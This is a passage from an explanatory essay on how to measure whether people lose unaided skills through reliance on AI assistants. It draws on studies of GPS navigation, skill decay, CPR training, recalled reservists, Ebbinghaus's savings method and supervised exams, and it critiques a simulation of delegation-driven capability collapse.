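The researchers still think GPS probably caused the decline. They argue that if people had turned to GPS because they were bad at finding their way, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction as poor, and they did not (0.07). This argument works only if people know how well they navigate. In the study, self-ratings had no clear relationship with performance in the second maze. In the first, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then made more mistakes with the new pairs.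 A poor navigator could therefore use GPS heavily and still give a high self-rating. Among the 13 who returned, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating could have been almost anything, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98.

### Pooling the evidence

Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18.

| Outcome | What people did | Correlation with GPS use (95% interval) |
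|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | Pointed towards places, estimated distances or drew maps | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Wayfinding | Found, followed or retraced a route | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.41) |
| Sense of direction | Rated themselves | −0.25 (−0.39 to −0.12) |

The wayfinding result is little help in judging unaided ability. In eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review, people in the GPS group still had GPS while they found their way, so the researchers measured assisted performance. Miola and colleagues also judged about 70% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias. Only two studies followed people over time, and one was the Montreal study.

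We can learn very little about any one person from a correlation of −0.18. Differences in GPS use would account for about 3% of the variation in environmental knowledge (0.18² = 0.032). In about 56% of randomly chosen pairs of people, the heavier GPS user would know less, compared with 50% by chance. We would have to test Ruth to find out whether she could manage without GPS, because how much she uses it is a weak guide.

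A weak effect could still matter across a population. Suppose 20% of people fall below an adequate standard of spatial memory. If the whole association between GPS use and poorer spatial memory were causal, and everyone's GPS use rose by one standard deviation, about 25% would fall below that standard.

### Giving people GPS or a map

Researchers can rule out reverse causation by deciding who gets a navigation aid. Dahmani and Bohbot describe a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and others in which three groups walked six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and the third had no aid but had already walked each route once with a guide. At each destination, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route. The GPS group did worse at both than the group with no aid.

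Later results are less consistent. In their review, Miola and colleagues found six experiments that compared environmental knowledge with and without GPS. GPS users did worse in two, about the same in two, and better on at least one measure in the other two. In one of those last two, they were allowed to use GPS during the test. Only 7 of the review's 11 experiments reported assigning people at random, so the groups may not always have been comparable.

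These experiments mostly measure what people learn about a particular place in a short time. A driver who follows GPS across an unfamiliar town may learn little about that town but be as capable as ever of learning the next one without GPS. To detect a loss of ability, a researcher would have to change people's habits for months, then test them without GPS somewhere new.

In 2018, Fajnerová and others came closest to separating cause from habit. According to Miola and colleagues, participants used smart glasses with built-in GPS for about three hours a week over three months, and their wayfinding did not change significantly. But three hours a week may be too little to have an effect, and Miola and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as high.

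Researchers can also study what happens when people get more practice at navigating. *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency during a remote real world* (2025) describes a three-week programme in which 38 healthy adults aged 62 to 84 used a map on their phones to find places on a medical campus. Another 20 people walked just as far without having to find their way. Comparing the two groups' map drawing and pointing separates the effect of navigating from the effect of exercise. A long trial of GPS could likewise have two groups make similar journeys, one with spoken directions and the other with a map.

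### Feeling lost and getting lost

Other researchers have relied on questionnaires. In *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages about their GPS use, their anxiety about finding their way and their sense of direction. They concluded that the answers were consistent with the concern that GPS is keeping younger adults from developing navigation skills. These adults would then be like Tom, who never formed the skill. But people who feel anxious may use GPS more and rate themselves lower without navigating any worse. Younger adults have also had fewer years of travel to learn from.

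Topete and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own sense of direction with their performance on a navigation test. Among 249 young adults, those who felt more dependent on GPS tended to rate their sense of direction lower (a correlation of −0.56). Sixty-one of them also explored a virtual campus, then pointed towards its buildings and placed them on a map. Feeling dependent was more weakly correlated with performance on these tasks (−0.34). The correlation between performance and how often they said they used turn-by-turn directions was −0.23, which could be due to chance.

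The self-ratings probably give a stronger result because the questions overlap. People who say they need GPS to avoid getting lost are partly describing their sense of direction. Feeling dependent on GPS is also a poor measure of how much someone has used it. In the Montreal study, feeling dependent was strongly related to self-rated sense of direction (−0.58), but lifetime hours of GPS use were not.

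Self-ratings and test results also differ among older drivers. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 or over. Those who used GPS more often rated their orientation lower but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. GPS users also drove about 6,900 miles a year, compared with 5,500 for non-users. People who travel more have more reason to use GPS, but GPS may also let some people make journeys they would otherwise avoid, a benefit that a study of unaided ability alone would miss.

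### Millions of players

The phone game Sea Hero Quest is an easy way to observe how well people navigate. A player studies a map for as long as they like, then steers a boat to numbered checkpoints from memory. The app records the boat's path, and a shorter path earns a better score. In the first level, the player can see the goal from the start, so researchers can use that level to measure skill with the controls separately from navigation. *How the environment shapes our ability to navigate* (2022) explains that the researchers chose a game because navigation varies with age and gender, and they needed a very large sample to establish what is normal for each group.

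More than 4.3 million people have played the game. Walkowiak, Coutrot and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural determinants of the gap between self-estimated navigation ability and wayfinding performance*, analysed 383,187 of them from 46 countries. Players who rated themselves as better navigators performed better on average, but self-ratings explained only about 0.4% of the differences in performance, compared with 12% for age. Men in their sixties rated themselves higher than men in their twenties, yet performed much worse. Countries with higher average self-ratings did not perform better, so self-ratings would not be useful for ranking countries by ability.

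*Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding* (Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) compared game scores with the real wayfinding of 49 young adults in the streets of London and Paris. Participants had up to a minute to memorise a map, then had to find a series of doors and gates. The correlation between distance travelled in the game and in the streets was 0.46 in London and 0.57 in Paris, after the researchers excluded outliers. Game scores therefore account for about 21% to 32% of the variation in street performance, which is useful for comparing groups but too little to predict whether a particular person could find their way. The difference between men and women was also larger in the game (0.89 standard deviations) than in the streets (0.59).

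The virtual test worked less well for older people. Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*, repeated the London test with 20 people aged 54 to 74. On the hardest street route, the older group reached 79% of the goals, compared with 74% for the younger group. But on one level of the game, only 10% of the older group finished before a helpful arrow appeared, compared with 67% of the younger players. Anyone relying on that level would have badly underestimated how well the older group could navigate real streets. Yet it was the only one of the four wayfinding levels that predicted their street performance, with a correlation of 0.41 and an interval from −0.06 to 0.75. A test that works for young adults therefore needs to be checked in every other group that will take it.

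Goodroe and colleagues also cite a Sea Hero Quest study that found no association between reliance on GPS and navigation ability. This makes a large effect of GPS less likely, but the sample was limited to people who chose to play a navigation game and kept going. Coutrot and colleagues note that the number of players fell rapidly from level to level. Walkowiak and colleagues' analysis required players to complete six wayfinding levels, and fewer than 9% of all players were included. If weak navigators gave up early, the average score is too high, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not correct it.

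A similar game for Ruth's task could show players an electricity bill and ask which charge is wrong. The researchers would have to compare scores with how well people dispute real bills. Players could also ask an AI assistant to check the bill, a problem Sea Hero Quest mostly avoids because navigation apps can't guide a boat through an imaginary lake. The researchers would therefore have to supervise some players to see how much hidden help was raising the other scores.

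### A design for studying AI use

A study of AI and unaided ability should start testing people before they use an assistant heavily. It is too late to do that for Ruth, but an employer could test new staff before giving them access. Researchers would then repeat the test every six months or so, with new bills and no AI each time.

Between tests, researchers should measure participants' AI use from usage records, with the participants' permission. Topete and colleagues recommend tracking GPS use this way because people may not remember or report it accurately. Records of assistant use should distinguish requests for a finished letter from requests for advice, since the withdrawal experiments suggest that these have different effects.

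With at least three rounds of tests, the researchers can see which change came first. If people with low scores in the first round use the assistant more by the second, weak writers are turning to it for help. If people start with equal scores and the heavier users then decline more, the assistant becomes a more plausible cause. Something else could still explain both the heavier use and the decline, such as a promotion that might leave someone with less time to write and more reason to delegate. To reduce this doubt, the researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the staff to write every fourth letter without the assistant.

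The study also needs about 240 people at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.18. That is more than eighteen times as many as Dahmani and Bohbot retested. If half the participants dropped out, the study would have to start with about 480.

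## Estimating how fast unused skills decline

Whether testing staff every six months is often enough to catch a decline depends on how quickly the skill fades. The retention interval is the time from the end of training, or the last practice, to the next test. A decay curve shows how well people are expected to perform after retention intervals of different lengths.

Ruth's score of 52 doesn't show a decline by itself, because she might always have written letters at that level. Her earlier score of 71 shows that she lost 19 points in two years, but not when. If she declined steadily, she fell below her threshold of 60 after about 14 months. If she lost most of her skill early and then levelled off near 50, she fell below it within eight months. A third test in between could have shown which happened.

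Taking a test gives people practice, which can raise their score on the next one. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes a way to measure this effect with three groups. The first takes only the earlier test, the second takes only the later one, and the third takes both. If the third group does better than the second on the later test, the earlier test probably helped.

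### Three meta-analyses

Meta-analyses of skill decay combine studies that used different scoring systems, so they express each loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the average falls by one standard deviation, the average person scores lower than about 84% of people did at the end of training.

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues collected 189 results from 53 articles and left out 11 outliers. They included only periods in which people did not use the skill at all.

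| Time without practice | Results | People | Average change (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |

The figures vary unevenly because the studies in each row tested different people on different tasks, so they don't form a decay curve. Read as one, they would show people recovering between the second week and the third month, which is unlikely without practice. Half the results come from intervals of a week or less, and only three from intervals of more than a year.

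The paper's summary gives the loss after a year as 1.4 standard deviations, but its table gives 1.27. A loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average participant did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training, not that they performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, as Arthur and colleagues interpret it. The average loss would be about 3 marks if the standard deviation was 2 marks, and 21 if it was 15.

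In a 2013 meta-analysis that covered only training relevant to organisations, Wang and colleagues found smaller losses, with an estimated average of 0.38 across 111 results. According to Tatel, the loss was 0.08 right after training and 0.71 after 90 to 180 days, and none of the results came from longer intervals.

The largest review is Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covers skills that involve physical action, such as operating equipment or inserting a breathing tube. Accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, while speed fell by 0.06. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the review, gives these estimates:

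| Time without regular use | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.48 | −0.72 | −1.18 | −2.12 |
| Speed | −0.33 | −0.52 | −0.90 | −1.66 |
| Measures combining both | −0.77 | −0.96 | −1.33 | −2.07 |

The estimates for two years are the least reliable, because only 14 of the 493 intervals in the dissertation were longer than a year. Interval length also explained only 5% to 15% of the differences between results, so the average line poorly predicts the decline of any particular skill.

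### Why some skills last longer

According to older reviews, thorough original learning protects best against decay. Arthur and colleagues could hardly test this because only 30 of their results included the necessary information. But they cite research by Harry Bahrick in which people with previous training remembered more than others who had scored equally well at the end of a course. So if Tom took a course and reached Ruth's old score of 71, he might lose the skill faster than she did.

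Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, the dissertation behind Wang and colleagues' review, also links greater mental demands with more decay. Reading a contract or writing a complaint is mentally demanding, so these skills probably fade faster than those in Tatel and Ackerman's review, but we can't say by how much.

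In Arthur and colleagues' data, accuracy fell about three times as much as speed (1.00 compared with 0.32). Tatel found a much smaller difference, which could be due to chance. People can also trade speed for accuracy, or the reverse. For example, an out-of-practice typist can avoid mistakes by typing more slowly. A tester should therefore record both how long Ruth takes and how good her letter is.

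The average loss was 0.94 when the test conditions matched the training conditions and 2.07 when they differed. The second figure comes from only four results, but the difference is still a good reason to keep conditions the same across tests.

In Tatel's analysis, accuracy also declined 0.11 standard deviations a month faster on artificial laboratory tasks than on real-world ones. A third of the accuracy results came from laboratory tasks, so the overall average probably overstates how fast people lose useful physical skills.

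### Resuscitation

Many people learn CPR, but few ever need to use it. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality CPR Skills*, Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise CPR every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly met a demanding standard for chest compressions, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every 3, 6 and 12 months, respectively.

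Most of the difference is between one month and three, which suggests that CPR skills fade quickly at first. But the monthly group had also practised many more times, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the length of the gap. The results include only 26 people from that group, compared with 46 to 48 from each of the others. If the less committed dropped out, the 58% is too high.

### Supervising the work instead of stopping it

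Ruth still reads the assistant's drafts and sometimes changes them, so she gets some practice at judging letters but almost none at composing them. Her judgement may therefore last longer than her writing. Arthur and colleagues can't tell us whether it does, because they excluded studies in which people practised during the interval, even if they only rehearsed the task mentally.

The closest evidence comes from studies in Tatel's analysis that gave people occasional chances to perform the skill. Their accuracy declined 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly than in studies without such chances. The difference for speed was 0.02, which could be due to chance. Occasional practice therefore seems to help, but it is different from watching an AI do the task.

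A trial could separate the two. Researchers would train people to the same standard, then randomly assign them to stop doing the task, to supervise an assistant that does it, or to keep doing it themselves. They would test different members of each group after three, six and twelve months, so that no one's score benefited from an earlier test.

### A simulated collapse

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a simulation to predict what happens as people delegate more work to AI. *H* is a person's capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate. Capability changes at the rate

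*α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part is learning, which requires practice and so shrinks as people delegate more. Learning is also slow for people with little skill, though the small number *ε* lets someone with no skill learn a little. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. At the paper's baseline rates (*α* = 0.05, *β* = 0.03 and *ε* = 0.01), someone with a capability of 0.8 gains about 0.005 per step if they delegate 10% of tasks and loses about 0.021 if they delegate 90%.

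Delegation changes at the rate

*γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here *K* is the AI's capability and *D̄* is the average share that people delegate. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate a lot. Losing skill makes delegation more attractive, which causes further skill loss.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps and repeated this 50 times for each value of *K*. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, people's capability stayed above 0.80. People's capability fell to 0.59 when the AI's was 0.85, and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. The paper places a critical threshold at about 0.85, where the fall was steepest.

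It also recommends doing 20% of tasks without AI, or roughly one day a week. With the AI at 0.90, this raised average capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which Park and colleagues describe as preserving 92% more capability. But the simulated people had started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their ability and ended well below 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Only the policy of doing 40% of tasks without AI passed that threshold, at 0.528.

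Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and accept that current evidence doesn't support a sudden collapse. The threshold's position probably also depends on the simulated people's starting skill. Someone who starts at 0.8 has a direct incentive to delegate only once the AI exceeds 0.8, which is close to the predicted threshold.

The evidence for the forgetting rates is weak too. Park and colleagues estimate a separate rate for each of four skills, each from a single figure. Any single loss over a known period produces a rate, so matching all four figures doesn't test the model. For school maths, they use the 17% gap between Turkish students and a control group, but those students may have failed to learn the material rather than forgotten it. For navigation, they convert a correlation of −0.68 from the Montreal GPS study into a 30% loss, but a correlation only measures how closely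 two things move together, so it can't show how much skill anyone lost.

Park and colleagues also fit the first equation to maths scores in the OECD's school tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but the OECD average fell only from 500 to 472, and such a gradual decline can't show whether a collapse would follow. They accept that these data can't establish that technology caused the fall.

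### The share who fail and the average loss

For the fourth skill, flying, Park and colleagues report that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of autopilot. They treat this as a 38% loss of average capability and say the approximation holds if nearly all pilots used to pass.

It doesn't. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a hundred pilots all score 71. If each loses two points, failures rise from 0% to 100%, while the average falls by less than 3%. If they all start at 95 and fall to 71, the average drops by a quarter and nobody fails. Everyone passed at the start in both cases, but the share who failed was no guide to the average loss. (These scores and those in the next paragraph are invented.)

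The error remains when pilots' scores vary. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, and about 2% of pilots fail at first. For 38% to fail, the average has to drop only to about 71.5, a loss of 11%. Treating the 38% failure rate as the loss of skill would make the estimated rate of forgetting about four times too high.

Likewise, although 95% of the medical students failed, they may have lost far less than 95% of their skill. We can still use the failure rate to count how many people could manage without an aid, but we need the actual scores to estimate a decay curve.

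### Setting a retest interval

A retest should come before the person is likely to fall below the adequacy threshold. To estimate when that will happen, a tester needs the person's margin above the threshold (*M*), the loss expected soon after practice stops (*a*) and the further loss each month (*b*). With all three in standard deviations, the time available is

(*M* − *a*) / *b* months.

Suppose Ruth practises until she scores 71 again, then goes back to using the assistant. If the standard deviation of scores on the test is 10 points (an invented figure), her margin of 11 points is 1.1 standard deviations. Tatel's line for accuracy has an early loss of 0.25 and a monthly loss of 0.08, so she would reach 60 after (1.1 − 0.25) / 0.08, or about ten and a half months. On the line for measures that combine speed and accuracy, which has an early loss of 0.58 and a monthly loss of 0.06, she would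 reach 60 in less than nine months. *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, a study by Australia's defence research agency (DSTO), likewise found that a training model's results depend greatly on how it represents learning and retention.

Both lines describe average losses in physical skills, and letter-writing may fade much faster. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy results typically differed from the average line by about 0.65 standard deviations. If Ruth's letter-writing declines by that much more than average, her score would fall to 60 after two and a half months, so the first retest should come after about two months.

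After that, her own scores are a better guide than the averages. If she scores 67 at the first retest, she has lost two points a month and at that rate would reach 60 in another three and a half months, so the next test should come within three months. If she then scores 65, her decline has slowed to two points in three months. She would then have more than seven months before reaching 60, and the following test can wait six months.

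These differences are small, and a marker could easily be a few points too generous or too strict, so Ruth should write at least two letters each time and the tester should average the scores. The test letters also give her some practice, so if she stops taking the tests, her skill may fade faster than these scores suggest.

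## Measuring how long it takes to regain a skill

Regular tests can warn Ruth that she has dropped below 60, but she also needs to know how long it would take her to get back. Suppose two shop managers, Leila and Marcus, each score 0.3 out of 1 when they do a month's accounts without AI, and an adequate score is 0.6. Leila once took 40 hours to learn the task to that standard, then left it to an assistant for three years. With some old accounts to practise on, she is back at 0.6 in 6 hours. Marcus never learned and needs all 40. (They and their figures are invented.)

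Like Ruth and Tom, Leila and Marcus have the same score today, but Leila would have a usable fallback after a day's practice, while Marcus would have to practice for a full working week.

### Ebbinghaus's savings measure

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure of this difference in 1885:

savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

Leila's savings are (40 − 6) / 40 = 0.85, or 85%. Marcus's are zero because he has no earlier learning to draw on. The original learning time and the relearning time must be for reaching the same standard. If Leila's original 40 hours had taken her to 0.9, comparing them with the 6 hours she needs to reach 0.6 would exaggerate her savings.

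Ebbinghaus tested only himself, using lists of nonsense syllables. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated his experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, with Dros as the only subject. Over about 70 hours, Dros learned lists of eight rows, each with 13 syllables, until he could recite every row once without a mistake. He relearned each list 20 minutes to 31 days later.

| Time before relearning | Ebbinghaus's savings | Dros's savings |
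|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1 day | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 6 days | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 31 days | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The last row shows how easily the measure can mislead. Dros had to learn all the 31-day lists near the start of the experiment, when he was learning faster. He later slowed down, perhaps from tiredness or because the old lists interfered with the new ones, so forgetting was not the only reason relearning took longer. Correcting for this raises his savings at 31 days to 0.14. Leila's result could be distorted in the same way if she first learned the accounts at 25, with a good teacher, and relearned them alone at 50.

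Dros also tried to recall each row after reading it once at the start of relearning. His recall declined much less over the intervals than his savings did. A tester should therefore record both the first score and the relearning time, since neither can reliably replace the other.

Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, explain why psychologists largely abandoned the savings method. People get better at the procedure itself, and results are unreliable when people must recite the material perfectly, though a lower standard such as 80% correct helps. Savings of different sizes are also hard to compare unless people learn at a steady rate. Murre and Chessa prove that if people do learn at a steady rate, savings don't depend on how well they originally learned the material. The steady-rate assumption closely fits Ebbinghaus's lists, but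 it may not fit practical skills, because beginners often improve quickly and then slow down.

Hours of relearning are more useful than savings for judging whether someone has a real exit option. Savings of 85% leave 6 hours of relearning for a skill that took 40 hours to learn, but 60 hours for one that took 400. Savings are better for distinguishing a lost skill from one that never formed, but calculating them requires the original learning time. Ruth never recorded hers for writing complaint letters, so a tester would have to use a figure from similar beginners. If she originally learned at Tom's pace, her savings are also 85%.

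### Soldiers recalled from civilian life

The US Army needs to know how quickly former soldiers can relearn their skills because it may recall them from the Individual Ready Reserve. Members of the reserve have returned to civilian life but, according to Task & Purpose, can still be called to active duty in a war or national emergency.

In *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994) studied 76 volunteers during a 1993 exercise. The volunteers had been away from active duty for periods ranging from seven months to more than ten years. They retrained for five days and spent the last three on 18 engineering tasks, such as tying knots, assembling a bridge and laying mines.

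Before each task, instructors invited anyone who thought they could already do it to take the test immediately. Very few volunteered, and those who did generally failed. After a demonstration and a short practice session, soldiers completed more than 80% of their practical tests without mistakes or prompting.

But they took these tests soon after watching an instructor, and Wisher and colleagues warn that one success may only show short-term memory. The researchers also gave a written test before and after the five days, with different questions each time. The average score on the retrained tasks rose from 62% to 74%, while the score on material left out of the training stayed at 48%. This suggests the gain came from the training and not just from getting used to the test.

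The share of soldiers who reached the 70% standard rose from 38% to 63%. The results varied with experience and with scores on the Army's general aptitude test:

| Previous service and aptitude | Soldiers | Reached 70% before | Reached 70% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, upper half | 18 | 78% | 100% |
| Initial training only, upper half | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Full tour, lower half | 18 | 44% | 50% |
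| Initial training only, lower half | 22 | 9% | 36% |

The second row is the best evidence that people who score low can still have a usable fallback. Only a quarter of these soldiers met the standard on arrival, but after five days their average score on the retrained tasks matched that of similar soldiers finishing a first tour of two or three years. The third row shows that experience does not always make relearning quick, since only one more soldier in that group met the standard after retraining.

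Time away had no systematic effect on the soldiers' starting scores or their gains, but some of the groups compared were very small. Wisher and colleagues also caution against applying their findings to anything other than step-by-step procedures, so the findings may not hold for a task like writing a persuasive letter.

Training stopped after five days whether or not soldiers had reached the standard, so the study didn't measure how long they needed. For the 37% who hadn't reached it, we know only that five days wasn't enough. The study also had no group of complete beginners, so we can't calculate savings. The Army's plans allowed about two weeks for a rapid refresher, four weeks for a fuller one, and up to several months for retraining in a specialty.

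In an earlier study, *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM*, Evans (1992) followed 241 infantrymen recalled for the 1991 Gulf War through ten days of refresher training. About halfway through, 89% of those tested met the standard for hitting targets with a machine gun, and 88% adjusted their rifle sights within the allowed 18 rounds. But the Army had recalled only people who had joined the reserve in the previous 12 months, and Evans had no scores from before the training, so most of these soldiers may never have lost the skills.

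Evans also found that reluctance can look like lost ability. Only 51% of the soldiers who attempted every part of a fitness test passed all of it, and several said they had aimed for the minimum. Those who felt negatively about being recalled averaged 185 points, compared with 204 for the others. Someone who resents having to relearn a task may likewise take longer than they need to.

### Pilots and clinicians who return

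Physical control of an aircraft seems to come back fast. Fleishman and Parker, in *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill* (1962), trained people on a laboratory task that resembled flying. Even after two years without practice, people had lost little skill, and they regained what they had lost within the first few minutes. A returning pilot needs longer, because navigating and diagnosing faults depend on thinking skills, which seem to fade more.

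Aviation rules set minimum amounts of retraining. An American private pilot who has gone two years without a flight review needs at least an hour each of flight and ground instruction before flying as pilot in command again. The instructor signs the pilot off only when satisfied, so many may need more. European guidance from 2011 based retraining for an aircraft type on how long ago the pilot's qualification had expired. It recommended no extra training for a lapse of under three months, at least two sessions for up to a year, at least three for up to three years, and the full initial course after that.

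Some health regulators also base retraining requirements on time away from practice. In the United Kingdom, the Health and Care Professions Council, which registers physiotherapists and paramedics among others, has required 30 days of updating after two to five years out of practice and 60 days after longer absences. These figures are administrative rules, and a physiotherapist can complete the 30 days without anyone measuring how long she needed to regain her skills.

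Grace, Korinek and colleagues directly tested 62 returning American doctors in *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (2010). About a quarter had little or nothing to relearn, while about 40% had substantial gaps. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. The engineers' results showed no such pattern, and the difference may be due to changes in medicine while the doctors were away. Returning doctors have to learn some things for the first time, as Ruth would if her electricity company had changed its complaints procedure.

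The study of doctors doesn't report how long they took to catch up. Surgeons may need to relearn skills after much shorter breaks. *Prevention of surgical skill decay* (2013) warns that military medical staff may lose specialised skills, such as keyhole surgery, that they don't use during a deployment.

### A test procedure

A test of regain time has to continue until people reach the standard or a limit set in advance. For complaint letters, it could work like this:

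1. Choose the standard, the practice material and the limit before anyone starts. Ruth's might be a score of 60, a folder of marked sample letters and 20 hours.
2. Have her write two letters without any warm-up. Their average is her first-attempt score, which shows what she could do at no notice.
3. Give her a fixed block of practice, such as two hours.
4. Have her write two more letters, about new bills of equal difficulty. The marker shouldn't know how much she has practised.
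5. Repeat the last two steps until both letters in a pair score at least 60, or she reaches the limit.
6. Test her again a week later, because a skill that returns for an afternoon is of little use.

One letter per block would let too many people pass by luck. Suppose someone's letters average 55 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Each letter has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 60, so this person has a 58% chance of passing at least once in five blocks without improving. If both letters in a block have to reach 60, the chance falls to about 12%.

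The results have to include people who never reach the standard. Suppose three out of five people take 4, 6 and 9 hours, and the other two are still below 60 after 20 hours (invented figures). The tester can report that three of the five reached the standard within 20 hours and that the median was 9 hours. Averaging only the three who succeeded gives 6.3 hours, which understates the average for the group. Recording the other two as 20 hours would also understate it, because they need more than that.

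If someone moves away after eight hours of practice without regaining the skill, the tester knows only that the person needed more than eight hours. Survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, can use this partial information. If people leave because they are bored or discouraged, the tester should record that, since they may be able to regain the skill but lack the persistence.

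### Testing as practice

Every test letter is also practice, so the tester should count the time spent on test letters as well as the practice blocks. If someone passes after three two-hour blocks and each letter takes half an hour, the six letters she wrote before the final pair add three hours to the six she spent in the blocks. Reporting only six hours would leave out a third of her practice.

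The procedure also brings Ruth back into practice after her two-year break, so testing her again the following month would show little about how she would cope after another long break. Dros avoided this problem by using different lists for different intervals. With a practical skill, the tester needs different people for each interval, as in a study of decay.

### Matching the time to the interruption

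Someone who needs six hours of practice to regain a skill could easily do it during a two-month outage, but not during a two-hour one. People also have to fit the practice into their days. If Ruth and Tom can each spare one hour an evening, she needs 6 days and he needs 40. The table uses invented figures to show how much of each interruption would remain once they could write an adequate letter.

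| Length of interruption | Ruth | Tom | Amira |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | None | None | All of it |
| 7 days | 1 day | None | 7 days |
| 60 days | 54 days | 20 days | 60 days |

The deadline for the task matters too. Ruth has thirty days to contest her bill, so she can wait out a two-hour outage. In a 60-day interruption, Tom would not reach the standard until ten days after his thirty-day deadline. A measurer should first check whether access is likely to return before the deadline. If it isn't, the person has to regain the skill early enough to finish the task on time.

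Relearning times also add up when all AI services fail at once. If Ruth needed six hours to relearn each of six tasks, she would need 36 evenings at an hour an evening, even though each task looks manageable when tested separately. She would have to start with the most urgent task.

### Whether the means of relearning would still exist

The soldiers in Wisher and colleagues' study had about one instructor for every six people, their own equipment, and dummy mines to practise on. Without these, they would probably have taken longer than five days to regain their skills.

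Organisations can neglect resources for retraining while still counting on people to relearn. West's *The Individual Ready Reserve*, a study written at the US Army War College, pointed out that recalled reservists lacked standardised and effective refresher programmes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that almost $18 million of the $72 million budgeted for mobilisation training in fiscal year 1988 went to other purposes. Both accounts are old and cover one reserve force, but an office that has an AI assistant write all its letters has a similar reason to cut its training budget.

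Manuals can preserve only part of a skill. In Army Times' *Can the US military preserve decades of wartime experience* (2026), Aaron Welch, an operations leader about to retire after more than two decades, says the Army can document procedures, but people build judgement through years of making decisions and living with the consequences. Ruth could relearn how to lay out a complaint from a booklet, but she might need an experienced adviser to tell her when a company's offer is worth accepting. Experienced advisers will be harder to find if advisers have stopped doing this work themselves.

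Even good teachers can't help everyone at once. In another invented example, 600 people in a town each need a six-hour course, and five teachers can each take six people a day. Together the teachers can retrain 30 people a day, so the last group has to wait until the twentieth day. A test of one person's regain time doesn't include this wait, so the measurer has to estimate it separately.

Relearning may also depend on AI. An assistant that explains mistakes could shorten Tom's forty hours, but he couldn't use it if all AI services had failed. If only his own provider had failed, a rival's assistant could tutor him, but it could also write the letter, so he wouldn't need to relearn the skill. The tester should therefore prepare for a general failure by measuring regain time with printed samples, human teachers and whatever else would still be available. A regain time measured with an AI tutor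 is still useful for someone who plans to give up AI and can relearn before cancelling the subscription.

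## Using supervised examinations as a record

Few people will take a test of how fast they can relearn a skill, but every year millions take proctored exams, which are supervised to keep out unauthorised help, including AI. Some of these exams go back decades, so their scores can show what people could do before chatbots existed, which no new test can.

### What the record needs

A series of exam scores is useful only if a change in the scores reflects a change in ability. That requires five things:

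- Supervisors keep AI out every year, and equally well.
- The exam covers the same skills each time.
- Examiners put the scores from different years on a common scale.
- Researchers know who takes the exam and who doesn't.
- The people taking it try.

Supervised exams exclude notes, colleagues and the internet as well as AI, so an exam score can understate someone's fallback capability. This matters less when comparing scores over time, provided the exam rules stay the same.

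School grades from different years are often not on a common scale, because examiners may give the top grade to a fixed share of candidates each year. England therefore runs a separate National Reference Test, in which a sample of pupils answers largely the same questions every year.

### Linking scores across years

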